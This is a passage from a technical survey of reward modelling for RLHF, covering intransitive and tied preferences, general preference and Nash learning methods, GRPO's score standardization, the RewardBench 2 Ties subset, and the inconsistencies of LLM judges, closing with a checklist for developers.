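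Predicting 50% for every pair gives an average loss of 0.69, whereas predicting the true percentages would give 0.50. The three items in the cycle get equal scores, as if they were tied. With those scores and θ = 3, a Rao–Kupper model would predict that half of the labels are ties, although no annotator declared a tie.

An uneven cycle gives a ranking instead. Suppose the majority for A over B is 90% and the other two are 60%.

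| Comparison | Share of people | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fitted order is A, C, B, which reverses two of the three majorities. Any order has to reverse at least one, and A, B, C would have reversed only one.

This happens because Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their average share of votes, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Borda rule, an 18th-century voting method. The rule can contradict majority preferences even when there is no cycle. If three of five people rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then A beats both rivals by three votes to two. But B averages 70% of the vote across its two comparisons, against 60% for A, so Bradley–Terry scores B about 0.3 higher. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) criticises RLHF for this failure to choose the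 answer that wins a majority against every other. B does have the advantage that nobody ranks it last.

The Borda rule is also sensitive to near-copies. If we add a paraphrase of B to the 80% cycle, and people find it equal to B, then A beats both versions of B and loses only to C, while C loses to both versions and beats only A. The best-fitting scores now put A 0.6 above C, although 80% of people prefer C to A. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could happen often wherever cycles are common. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted version of the loss that gives less weight to answers with many similar alternatives, but a developer then has to define similarity.

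Their survey also reports that if developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority label before training, the scores rank answers by the number of majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. It reports that a reward restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features may rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers, because fitting the other comparisons can reduce the total loss more than getting the unanimous pair right.

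### Scoring the pair instead of the answer

A network that takes both answers as input can represent a cycle, because its preferences don't have to fit a ranking. However, comparing every pair of nine answers takes 36 comparisons instead of nine scores, and the preferred answer may change when the two answers swap places. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems with what they call a general preference model.

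Their network reads one answer at a time and returns a short vector. In the simplest case, the vector has two numbers, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B. The score of A against B is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

and the probability that A wins is σ(s). Swapping the answers changes the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1, and an answer against itself gets exactly 50%. Longer vectors add up several such terms. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is Bradley–Terry.

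If the vectors all have the same length, the answers can be pictured as points on a circle. Then s is the squared length times the sine of the angle from A to B, so each answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Placing A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° with a squared length of 1.6 gives each a score of 1.39 against the next, which is a win probability of 80%. This is the same cycle that the Bradley–Terry model fitted as a tie.

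With enough dimensions, the model can fit any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. It has no tie outcome, but a developer can add one by replacing d with s in the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formulas. The most likely labels can then match any of the 729 patterns on four answers, including the two that no fixed threshold allows. The model would still not distinguish ties that came from indifference from ties that came from incomparability.

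Two dimensions cannot represent some simple preferences. Suppose a fourth answer beats A, B and C, which form a cycle. It would have to lie less than half a turn behind all three, which is impossible because three answers in a cycle surround the centre of the circle. Huang and colleagues' hybrid reward-cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary reward margin to s, so that an answer with a high enough scalar reward can beat every answer in a cycle.

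Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of artificial preference cycles by taking answers rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness and choosing which quality decided each comparison. Their model predicted 100% of the choices, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63%. This confirms the mathematics, since no ranking can get more than two thirds of such comparisons right. But the researchers constructed the cycles, so the result doesn't show that people have such preferences.

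On ordinary benchmarks, the gains depend on the test. The ranges below cover vectors of different lengths.

| Base model and benchmark | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 74.9% | 80.3–82.3% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 90.6% | 91.4–91.9% | – |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench 2 | 55.9% | 55.3–56.4% | 57.1–57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 69.7–70.1% | 70.7–71.0% |

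The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, whose study predates the hybrid, and the other two from Huang and colleagues. Gemma's gain of more than seven points on the older benchmark almost disappears on the newer one. The gains also can't show that the models captured cycles in human preferences, because the correct answers on these benchmarks don't form cycles, so one score per answer could in principle get everything right. More likely, the extra outputs or the limits on the models' scores made training easier.

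Huang and colleagues stress that their hybrid does better than Bradley–Terry on the part of RewardBench 2 that contains equally valid answers. With Llama, it scored 74.5% against 73.5%. The scores on this part are all multiples of 1/102, so the lead appears to be a single item. Removing parts of the hybrid also raised its average score in several cases, which suggests that differences of less than a point are mostly chance.

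### Policies that no rival can beat

A general preference model doesn't determine what the policy should do, because a cycle of preferences has no best answer. Wang and colleagues first proposed treating the problem as a game, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Munos and colleagues developed the idea for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

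Two policies each write an answer to the same prompt, and the preference model gives the probability that people prefer the first. Training looks for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any opponent. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can gain by changing strategy. In the 80% cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 80% of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins 50% against every opponent, so it is the equilibrium.

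In the uneven cycle, the equilibrium chooses A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry put A first. C does better here because it beats A and loses only to B, which wins just 60% of their comparisons. If A's majority over B rose from 90% to 95%, C's share would rise further, even though C isn't in that comparison, because the policy would need less of A to offset C's losses to B.

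Social choice theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no two answers split the vote evenly, it mixes answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The equilibrium policy always gives the fourth answer, even though nearly half of the people prefer the other answer in each comparison. Nash training therefore protects minorities and preserves variety only when no answer beats all the others.

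In practice, both players also pay a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalised game has a unique equilibrium. The original method, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of its current version and its starting point, and Munos and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. A common later method, self-play preference optimization (SPPO), works in rounds:

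1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The preference model estimates how often each answer would beat the others.
3. Training raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers the rest.

A theoretical argument favors Nash learning even when each annotator's choices follow Bradley–Terry. Annotators may have different utilities, and one comparison reveals little about how strong a preference is. Halpern and colleagues study the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility a policy achieves. The ratio depends on η, which measures how closely choices follow utilities. When η is large and there is no penalty, the ratio for Bradley–Terry is at least about η and might grow as fast as η². For Nash learning it is at most about η/2, and no other method that uses the same anonymous comparisons can guarantee a lower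 ratio. On an ordinary dataset, the two methods may perform equally well.

Most of the recent successors change the game or how training reaches the equilibrium. Some use more than two players or let one player move first, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* adds sensitivity to risk. Huang and colleagues start with only the scalar part of their hybrid model and phase in the cyclic part over later rounds. With a preference model based on Gemma 2B, a policy trained this way won 46.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard prompts, while SPPO with Bradley–Terry won 40.9%. With preference models based on Llama 3.1 8B, phasing in the cyclic part sometimes did worse than using both parts from the start. GPT models judged all these comparisons.

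Zhang and colleagues' policy results are more mixed. They trained a policy for three rounds with two algorithms and two sizes of preference model, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the policy's answers with its own. In all four combinations, training with the general preference model gave a final win rate 0.7 to 4 points higher than training with Bradley–Terry, but the answers were also 17% to 65% longer. When the benchmark corrected for length, the general preference model's win rate was 1.4 to 4.5 points lower in all four.

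*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) helps explain when the more complex methods matter. It measures how far a table of pairwise scores is from one that can be built by giving each answer its own number and adding or subtracting those numbers. On the log-odds scale, this distance is 0 for Bradley–Terry preferences and 1.39 for the 80% cycle, which is the full size of the cycle's pairwise scores. The paper proves that when the distance is small, the Nash policy stays close to the policy ordinary RLHF would produce if each answer's reward were its average pairwise score.

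Koriyama and Liang also propose an alternative to the game. Starting from one answer, the method draws another from the reference policy, favouring those that people prefer to the current answer, and repeats. They argue that this describes gradual improvement better than a contest against the worst possible opponent. For small distances, the first step is essentially ordinary RLHF, and the second adds the main correction for cycles. A developer who suspects mild cycles may therefore need only two rounds of training to get most of the benefit.

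### How often people's labels form cycles

Measuring cycles requires labels on all three pairs of a triple, and most preference datasets have too few comparisons per prompt. The clearest counts of cycles come from comparisons of search results. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2021), crowdworkers compared every pair among 12 documents for each of 12 queries. At least three workers judged each pair, and a weighted majority decided the label. In one version of the task, workers had to pick one of the two documents, and in another they could also mark a tie.

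With forced choices, 97 of the 2,640 triples (3.7%) were cycles. With the tie button, only 11 (0.4%) were. Part of the drop is automatic, because a triple with a tie can't be a strict cycle. But cycles were also less common among the triples without ties, at 1.9%. We would expect both changes if many forced cycles came from guesses between similar documents.

Hui and Berberich conclude that judgments with a tie option are not transitive in general, because only 75% of the triples passed their test. Their published counts allow a more precise conclusion. The test requires A to tie with C whenever A ties with B and B ties with C. If two items tie whenever their scores differ by less than a fixed threshold, A and C don't have to tie, so a triple can fail the test and still fit a single score.

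| Labels in the triple | Triples | Fit a ranking with groups of equals | Fit one score and a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 566 | 555 | 555 |
| One tie | 1,296 | 1,169 | 1,169 |
| Two or three ties | 778 | 248 | 778 |
| All | 2,640 | 1,972 (75%) | 2,502 (95%) |

Nearly four fifths of the failures consist of two ties and a win, the pattern in Luce's coffee example. A threshold can fit all of these without a second dimension or a cyclic model. In most of the remaining failures, one document beats a second and the second beats a third, but the first and third tie. The table considers each triple separately, so a single set of scores might fit fewer triples. Even so, in these data the lack of a threshold accounts for many more failures than cycles do.

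Individuals may be even more consistent. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study in which six trained judges made forced choices between documents, and 99% of the triples were transitive. But relevance to a search query is a narrower criterion than the quality of an AI answer, so cycles could be more common in preference data for language models. No comparable count seems to have been published for people's judgments of individual AI answers.

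Votes on Chatbot Arena offer some evidence about whole systems. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) examined 33,000 conversations with 20 models. Its rankings mostly agreed with the Elo ratings, but three of the weaker models formed a cycle. The dataset averages about 174 conversations per pair of models, so chance could reverse a close contest. A cycle near the bottom of a leaderboard also matters little to someone looking for the best system. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model selected from the data, although the votes violated stronger conditions that a ranking model would impose.

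### The case for keeping one score

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often intransitive but still uses a Bradley–Terry model, treating it as a smooth approximation to inconsistent labels. Its pipeline looks for places where the labels are hard to order, including cycles and near-ties, and collects more labels there. If a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model, the pipeline corrects the labels or gives them less weight.

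This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it can't test whether the cycles were noise. The trusted model gives each answer a single score, so it will contradict at least one label in every cycle, even when the cycle reflects real preferences. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses cycles to measure annotators' consistency, and states that this requires each annotator to apply the same fixed criteria throughout. That assumption is reasonable for grammaticality but less so for "which answer is better?", where tone may decide one comparison and accuracy the next.

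Benchmark accuracy will not reveal preferences that a single score cannot fit, so a developer has to look for cycles directly. In a small example from *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024), a ranking model got two of eight relationships wrong because of a cycle, but its average test accuracy was only two percentage points lower.

An affordable way to find the source of cycles is to have the same ten annotators judge all three pairs in each of 200 triples, with ties allowed. This takes 6,000 labels. If each annotator is consistent but the majority votes form a cycle, the cycle comes from disagreement between annotators. In that case, separate reward models for groups with different tastes would preserve more information than a cyclic model of the average. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit several reward models whose combined choices match the observed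 votes. If individual annotators' own labels form cycles, and those cycles run in the same direction when the annotators repeat the task, a general preference model is worth trying on that kind of prompt.

Without such evidence, one score with a tie outcome is the better default. It needs one pass per answer, works with standard reinforcement learning and doesn't require training against a changing opponent. A general preference model also needs only one pass per answer, but its measured gains over Bradley–Terry are small on the newer benchmark and turn into losses after correcting for length. The only human counts of this kind also suggest that most apparent intransitivity disappears once a model allows for non-transitive ties.

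## Testing a reward model on equally good answers, and what its errors do to the policy

When two answers are equally good, the margin between their scores may be tiny and reflect only wording. The harm from this margin depends on how the developer uses the scores, because some training methods enlarge small margins and others don't.

### How a small margin changes the odds

The best policy multiplies the odds of two answers by exp(d/β), where d is the margin between their rewards, so a margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 148. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.05 in most of its training runs, and at that value the same margin multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

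Suppose a user asks for a colour of the rainbow and the reference policy names each of the seven colours equally often. If the reward model scores "blue" 0.5 above the other six, the best policy at β = 0.1 answers "blue" 96% of the time. Even a margin of 0.1 raises the share of "blue" from 14% to 31%. Real training runs usually stop before they reach the best policy, so these shares are limits that a real run may not reach.

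Every answer is still correct, so the lack of variety matters only over many requests, for example when a writer asks for ten story ideas and gets the same idea in ten wordings. If the reward margin comes from a bias, such as a preference for length, it also pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt where the answers are otherwise equal.

Reward margins that reflect a real preference also reduce variety. Under Bradley–Terry, a margin of 0.5 means that 62% of people prefer one answer. If both answers are equally likely at first, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the less preferred answer less than 1% of the time. It would match the 62–38 split only at β = 1. Better handling of ties can stop the policy from choosing arbitrarily between equally good answers, but it can't preserve variety where people slightly prefer one.

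### When training standardizes the scores

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can enlarge small margins. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers and the reward model scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

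| Scores in the group | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |

GRPO treats the two groups identically, although the answers in the second are almost tied. The penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't grow with the advantages, so dividing them by the group's standard deviation has roughly the same effect as multiplying the penalty's coefficient, β, by that standard deviation. This changes β very little in the first group but makes the penalty about 90 times weaker in the second.

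*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers per group, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. A margin of 0.001 therefore counts as much as a margin of 3.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the danger of dividing scores by their standard deviation on each prompt. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the division leaves the noise at about 0.1. On a prompt where all the answers are equally good, the scores vary only because of noise, and the division increases that noise to 1. Noise therefore affects training most when there are no real differences in quality to learn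 from.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's updates that supports the same conclusion. For a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The minimum is therefore 100 times as high for a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 as for one whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

### What happens without the division

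The simplest remedy, used in a variant called Dr. GRPO, is to subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the original reason for leaving out the division was that, with right-or-wrong rewards, it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With the division, a right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but 1 if half the group is right.

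Li and colleagues tested the change with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 user prompts, with eight answers per prompt, and measured quality and the number of answers with distinct meanings.

| Policy | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
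| Diversity bonus, with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Diversity bonus, without the division | 55.2% | 5.49 |

GPT-4o judged the answers, and the win rates are corrected for length. Leaving out the division improved quality, which fits the explanation that the division had been amplifying noise. But leaving it out recovered only 0.20 of the 3.20 distinct answers lost in training, so most of the loss must have another cause. The factor exp(d/β) is an obvious candidate, since it reduces variety even when the training algorithm doesn't change the margins.

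The diversity bonus works more directly. A classifier trained on human judgments groups answers with the same meaning, and the bonus multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Before training with the bonus, the larger Llama 3.3 70B recommended Amazon four times out of four when asked for one shop that sells leather wallets. Afterwards, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. The example also shows that a policy can lack variety before training on these rewards.

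Multiplying scores by diversity has a weakness that Li and colleagues don't discuss. The product depends on where zero is, and comparisons don't determine that. If half of the group duplicates an answer with a score of −2, its score rises to −1, while a unique answer with the same original score stays at −2. A developer who uses this bonus should first shift the scores so that acceptable answers are well above zero, and expect the size of the shift to change the strength of the bonus.

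Dividing by the standard deviation isn't always harmful. It made little difference in Li and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend lists of items, rewarding each item by the share of people who had named it. In the worst case, the division gives an item named by one of 40 people the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run with this reward diverged, but once the researchers controlled list length, a smaller model trained normally and did better with the division than without it. They also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the overall scale steady without enlarging the differences within a nearly tied group.

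### Ignoring small differences

Some training methods skip groups in which every answer has the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how GRPO and two variants treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. One variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This works when rewards are 0 or 1, but a reward model's scores are almost never exactly equal, so a developer would instead need to skip every group whose standard deviation falls below some minimum.

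Rounding the scores is a less reliable solution. If a developer rounds to the nearest whole number, 1.49 becomes 1 and 1.51 becomes 2, so a margin of 0.02 turns into a margin of 1. Rounding also makes ties transitive, though human ties often aren't.

A fixed cut-off avoids both problems. For each answer, the developer counts the answers in the group that score lower by more than the cut-off, subtracts the number that score higher by more than the cut-off, and uses the result as the reward. With a cut-off of 0.85, scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 become −1, 0 and 1, while 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 all become 0. However, training no longer rewards real improvements smaller than the cut-off, and a margin of 1 counts as much as a margin of 5. The method would need testing before use.

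### Picking the best of several answers

Developers also use reward models without training a policy. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a small spurious margin has the same effect as a large one.

If a language model names each of the seven rainbow colours equally often and the reward model scores "blue" slightly above the rest, then "blue" is selected whenever it appears among the samples. That happens 46% of the time with four samples and 92% of the time with 16. The loss of variety grows with the number of samples, and no penalty limits it. Choosing at random among all the answers within a set margin of the top score would restore the variety with little loss of quality.

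A reward model that estimates its own uncertainty makes it possible to set a different cut-off for each prompt. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that draws many possible scores for each answer, which gives an estimate of the chance that the runner-up is better than the winner. Leaving out the 30% of prompts where this chance was highest raised the accuracy of best-of-n choices on one test of helpfulness from 65.7% to 72.2%. The paper uses the estimate to decide when to abstain. A chance near one half could also be a signal to pick at random, since either the two answers are equally good or the model can't tell which is better.

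### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts. In five of its six parts, a reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones. The sixth part, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Malik and colleagues wrote these prompts with some help from AI models.

The Ties score combines two tests:

- All the right answers must score higher than all the wrong ones.
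- The margin between right and wrong answers must be larger than the margin between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

If "red", "green" and "blue" score 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6 and "brown" scores 2.0, the reward model passes both tests. If the right answers instead score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.5, it passes only the first.

The second test compares margins within one model, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the result. This allows a fair comparison of reward models with different scales, but it also means that a model can pass and still reduce the variety of the policy's answers. In the first example, "red" scores 0.4 higher than "blue", which multiplies the odds of "red" over "blue" by 55 at β = 0.1.

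Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, Ties scores range from 67.2 to 90.6. The model with the best overall score ranks only tenth on Ties. The table shows five of the 21 models, with each one's Ties score and its average score on the benchmark's other five parts.

| Model | Overall | Average without Ties | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 84.7 | 81.2 |
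| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 78.5 | 90.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Malik and colleagues' model, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 75.4 | 77.0 | 67.2 |

With 102 prompts, a score near 80 has a standard error of about four points if we treat it as a simple percentage. A three-point difference between two models could therefore easily be due to chance, but the difference between 67 and 91 is much too large for that.

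Malik and colleagues also trained reward models, all with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. On the same combined training data, the best model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 54.1 on Ties, while the best built on the instruction-tuned version scored 76.4. With Qwen 2.5 7B, two training sets gave scores of 62.4 and 56.0 separately but 87.6 together. A reward model can therefore do well on Ties without a tie outcome in its loss if it starts from a capable model and has suitable data.

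These results are evidence against the view that forced rankings always produce large arbitrary margins. But the prompts are easy in that their answers are short and clearly right or wrong, so a model that mainly scores correctness will give the right ones similar scores. Two essays that people find equally good differ in many more ways, and the benchmark has no such pairs.

### Recent scores and missing ones

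Evaluations from 2026 often leave out the Ties score or calculate it differently. *EnGRICH* (2026) and *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both report an average of the five other parts. The method in *Beyond Rubrics* has a judge select a single best answer, so it doesn't naturally accommodate several right ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang and colleagues) reports only an overall score.

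Leaving Ties out of the average can change which model appears better. In the table above, LMUnit is ahead of the Qwen3 version of Skywork by 2.1 points overall, but behind it by about one point without Ties. An average over five parts therefore can't be compared with an average over all six, even though both may be reported as RewardBench 2 scores.

The highest recent Ties scores are 93 to 96, which *VERA* (2026) reports for judges built on Qwen3 8B and 14B. Those judges choose one of four answers, and the score is the share of correct choices. A judge can score perfectly while strongly preferring one correct answer, such as "blue", over another, such as "red". The scores are evidence that the judges recognise right answers, which is only the first half of what the official score measures.

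Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The overall RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, but the Ties score was less closely correlated with them than most other parts of the benchmark were. None of these tests directly measures whether a policy keeps giving varied answers, so the weaker correlation is no reason to ignore the Ties score.

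Overall accuracy is also a poor predictor of reinforcement learning results. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with nine reward models whose overall scores ranged from about 50 to 69, the policies' average results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models with higher scores, built on a different version of Llama from the policy, led to worse results, between 54.5 and 56.4. A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will suit a particular policy, so developers should test it on that policy's own answers.

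### Why ordinary accuracy misses the problem

Most tests of reward models use only pairs with a winner, so the resulting accuracy contains no information about equally good answers.

Researchers in machine translation dealt with the same problem a few years earlier. Their automatic metrics score translations, and human raters often judge two translations equally good. In *Ties Matter* (2023), Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed an accuracy measure that gives credit for ties. A metric is correct on a pair if its scores give the same result as the human raters, whether that is the same winner or a tie. Two scores count as tied if they differ by less than a cut-off, and the procedure selects the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy.

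For example, suppose a test set has 100 pairs. People prefer one answer in 60 of them and find the answers equally good in the other 40. Two reward models each score the preferred answer higher in 48 of the 60 pairs, so both have an ordinary accuracy of 80%. If margins below each model's best cut-off count as ties, each model loses six of those 48. The first model's margin is below its cut-off on 34 of the 40 ties, and the second model's on only 12.

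| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, ties left out | 80% | 80% |
| Wins predicted correctly | 42 | 42 |
| Ties predicted correctly | 34 | 12 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 76% | 54% |

Ordinary accuracy makes the models look equal, although the second will push a policy towards arbitrary choices much more often.

Tie-aware accuracy depends on how common ties are in the test set. A model that labelled every pair a tie would score 40% here, but 80% if 80% of the pairs were ties. Anyone reporting the measure should include this always-tie score as a baseline. The cut-off should be chosen on separate pairs, because choosing it on the test pairs slightly inflates the result.

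A second measure, which needs no cut-off, is the chance that a tied pair has a smaller margin than a pair with a clear winner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same test for disagreement rather than ties. It doesn't depend on the scale of the scores or the share of ties, so it is better for comparing models across datasets. However, it ignores which answer scores higher, so it has to accompany ordinary accuracy.

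### AI judges with inconsistent verdicts

Both measures need reliable labels, and many labels now come from language models. The Tulu dataset that Malik and colleagues used for training contains 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. If such a judge gives inconsistent verdicts on close pairs, a reward model trained on those verdicts will learn the inconsistencies, and it will score higher on a test based on those verdicts for reproducing them.

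*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges of answers from sets of three language models. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged its preferences. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of prompts. The rate was highest when the three language models were similar in quality.

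For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate of cycles was 21% to 23% in every comparison. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of cases, so its verdicts were not much more consistent than guesses. Changing the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. Both judges are old, and current ones may do much better, but the same mechanism should apply to any judge that has to choose between answers it can't tell apart.

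Order bias explains only some of GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive verdicts, since the model also gave them on some prompts where its preferences were the same in both orders. Having it reason step by step reduced the order bias but made non-transitive verdicts more common.

Allowing the judge to declare ties increased both problems. This seems to conflict with the experiment on search results, where a tie button made cycles among human judgments much rarer. The difference may be because the study counted two ties and a win as a violation, a pattern that a judge with a consistent threshold would often produce.

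Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, do count this pattern. They define two kinds of inconsistency:

- A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C.
- A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C.

Only the first pattern conflicts with a fixed threshold for ties. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 15.2% of groups contained at least one inconsistency. Each group had four or five answers, which form four or ten triples, so the rate per triple was much lower, perhaps 2% to 4%. Wang and colleagues found that most of the inconsistencies involved ties, so much of what they measured may be ordinary non-transitive indifference, which doesn't need to be fixed.

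The ties are also doubtful. In the standard procedure, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and the researchers record a tie if the verdicts differ. Such a tie may mean only that the judge favours whichever answer comes first. A reward model trained on it would learn that the answers are equally good, even though the judge never rated them as equal.

TrustJudge uses the judge's probabilities instead of only its most likely verdict. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 60% chance of being better, answer B 30% and a tie 10%. With the answers in reverse order, it gives A 35%, B 50% and a tie 15%. The standard procedure records a tie because the most likely verdict changed from A to B. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives A 0.95, B 0.80 and a tie 0.25, so A wins.

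With this and a related method, the share of inconsistent groups fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Some of the improvement is automatic, because a judge that gives fewer ties has fewer chances to give inconsistent ones. Agreement with human-checked verdicts also rose, by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the judge. But that measure counts a tie as wrong when the correct verdict names a winner, so in those cases replacing a tie with even a random guess can only raise the score. In the example, 0.95 against 0.80 is close to an even split, and a soft label of 0.54 for A would describe the judge's preference better than either a win or a tie.

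Wang and colleagues also let users set a tolerance below which the judge declares a tie, and recommend a small positive value. This is the same idea as a cut-off on reward margins, and it makes explicit what counts as a tie.

Other work, such as *ELSPR* (2025), filters non-transitive preferences out of the data before training AI judges. Developers who do this should remove only patterns that a fixed threshold can't explain. If a filter discards every case in which A ties with B, B ties with C and C beats A, it removes some of the best evidence about where the threshold lies.

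Consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is good. A judge that always declared a tie would give the same verdict whichever order the two answers appeared in, but it would be wrong on most pairs. *VERA* reports results on a test whose human labels include ties, where a judge gets credit only if its verdict is the same in both orders and matches the human label. With Qwen3 14B, the new training method raised this score from 60.9% to 62.5%, while the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders fell from about 90% to 87%.

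### A checklist

A developer can run the following checks on a reward model and its labels with a few hundred prompts.

1. **Swap the order of the answers.** An ordinary reward model reads one answer at a time, so the order can't affect its scores. The check is for the people or AI judges who supply the labels. If a verdict changes with the order, the developer should mark the label as unstable and not record it as "equally good". If most of the changes favour the first answer, the labels have an order bias, which more labels in the same order won't remove.

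2. **Score paraphrases.** For about 100 answers, write five paraphrases each, and have someone confirm that they are equally good. The standard deviation of the scores within each set estimates the reward model's noise. If it is 0.07, two paraphrases typically differ by about 0.1, which changes their odds by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1. If it is 0.35, the factor is about 140. With GRPO, the developer should also compare this noise with the standard deviation of the policy's own groups of answers. Where the two are similar, training on the prompt mostly amplifies noise, and skipping the prompt is safer.

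3. **Count cyclic triples and compare them with chance.** A reward model's own scores can't form a cycle, so this check also concerns the labels. The developer needs winners for all three pairs in each triple and a set of scores fitted to other labels. For each triple, multiply the three predicted win probabilities around the cycle, do the same in the other direction, and add the two products. The sum is the chance of a cycle from noise alone. If it averages 13% over 200 triples, we would expect about 26 cycles, and more than 36 would be hard to explain as noise.

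4. **Plot the margins on human-labelled ties.** Collect a few hundred pairs that people called equally good, and plot their margins next to those of pairs with a clear winner. The margins on ties should be much narrower, unlike those of the translation model that Chen, Yang and colleagues trained without ties. To look for a length bias, subtract the shorter answer's score from the longer one's. If the average over all the ties is clearly above 0, the reward model favours length even where people don't. The same plot works for other features, such as headings or a confident tone.

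5. **Measure the policy's variety.** Choose prompts with many good answers, sample each one ten times before and after training, and count the distinct answers. The other checks can miss a problem that appears only on the new policy's answers, which may differ from anything in the reward model's training data. If variety falls sharply, retraining with a larger β, and without the division if the developer uses GRPO, will help to show whether the training settings or the reward model's margins are responsible.
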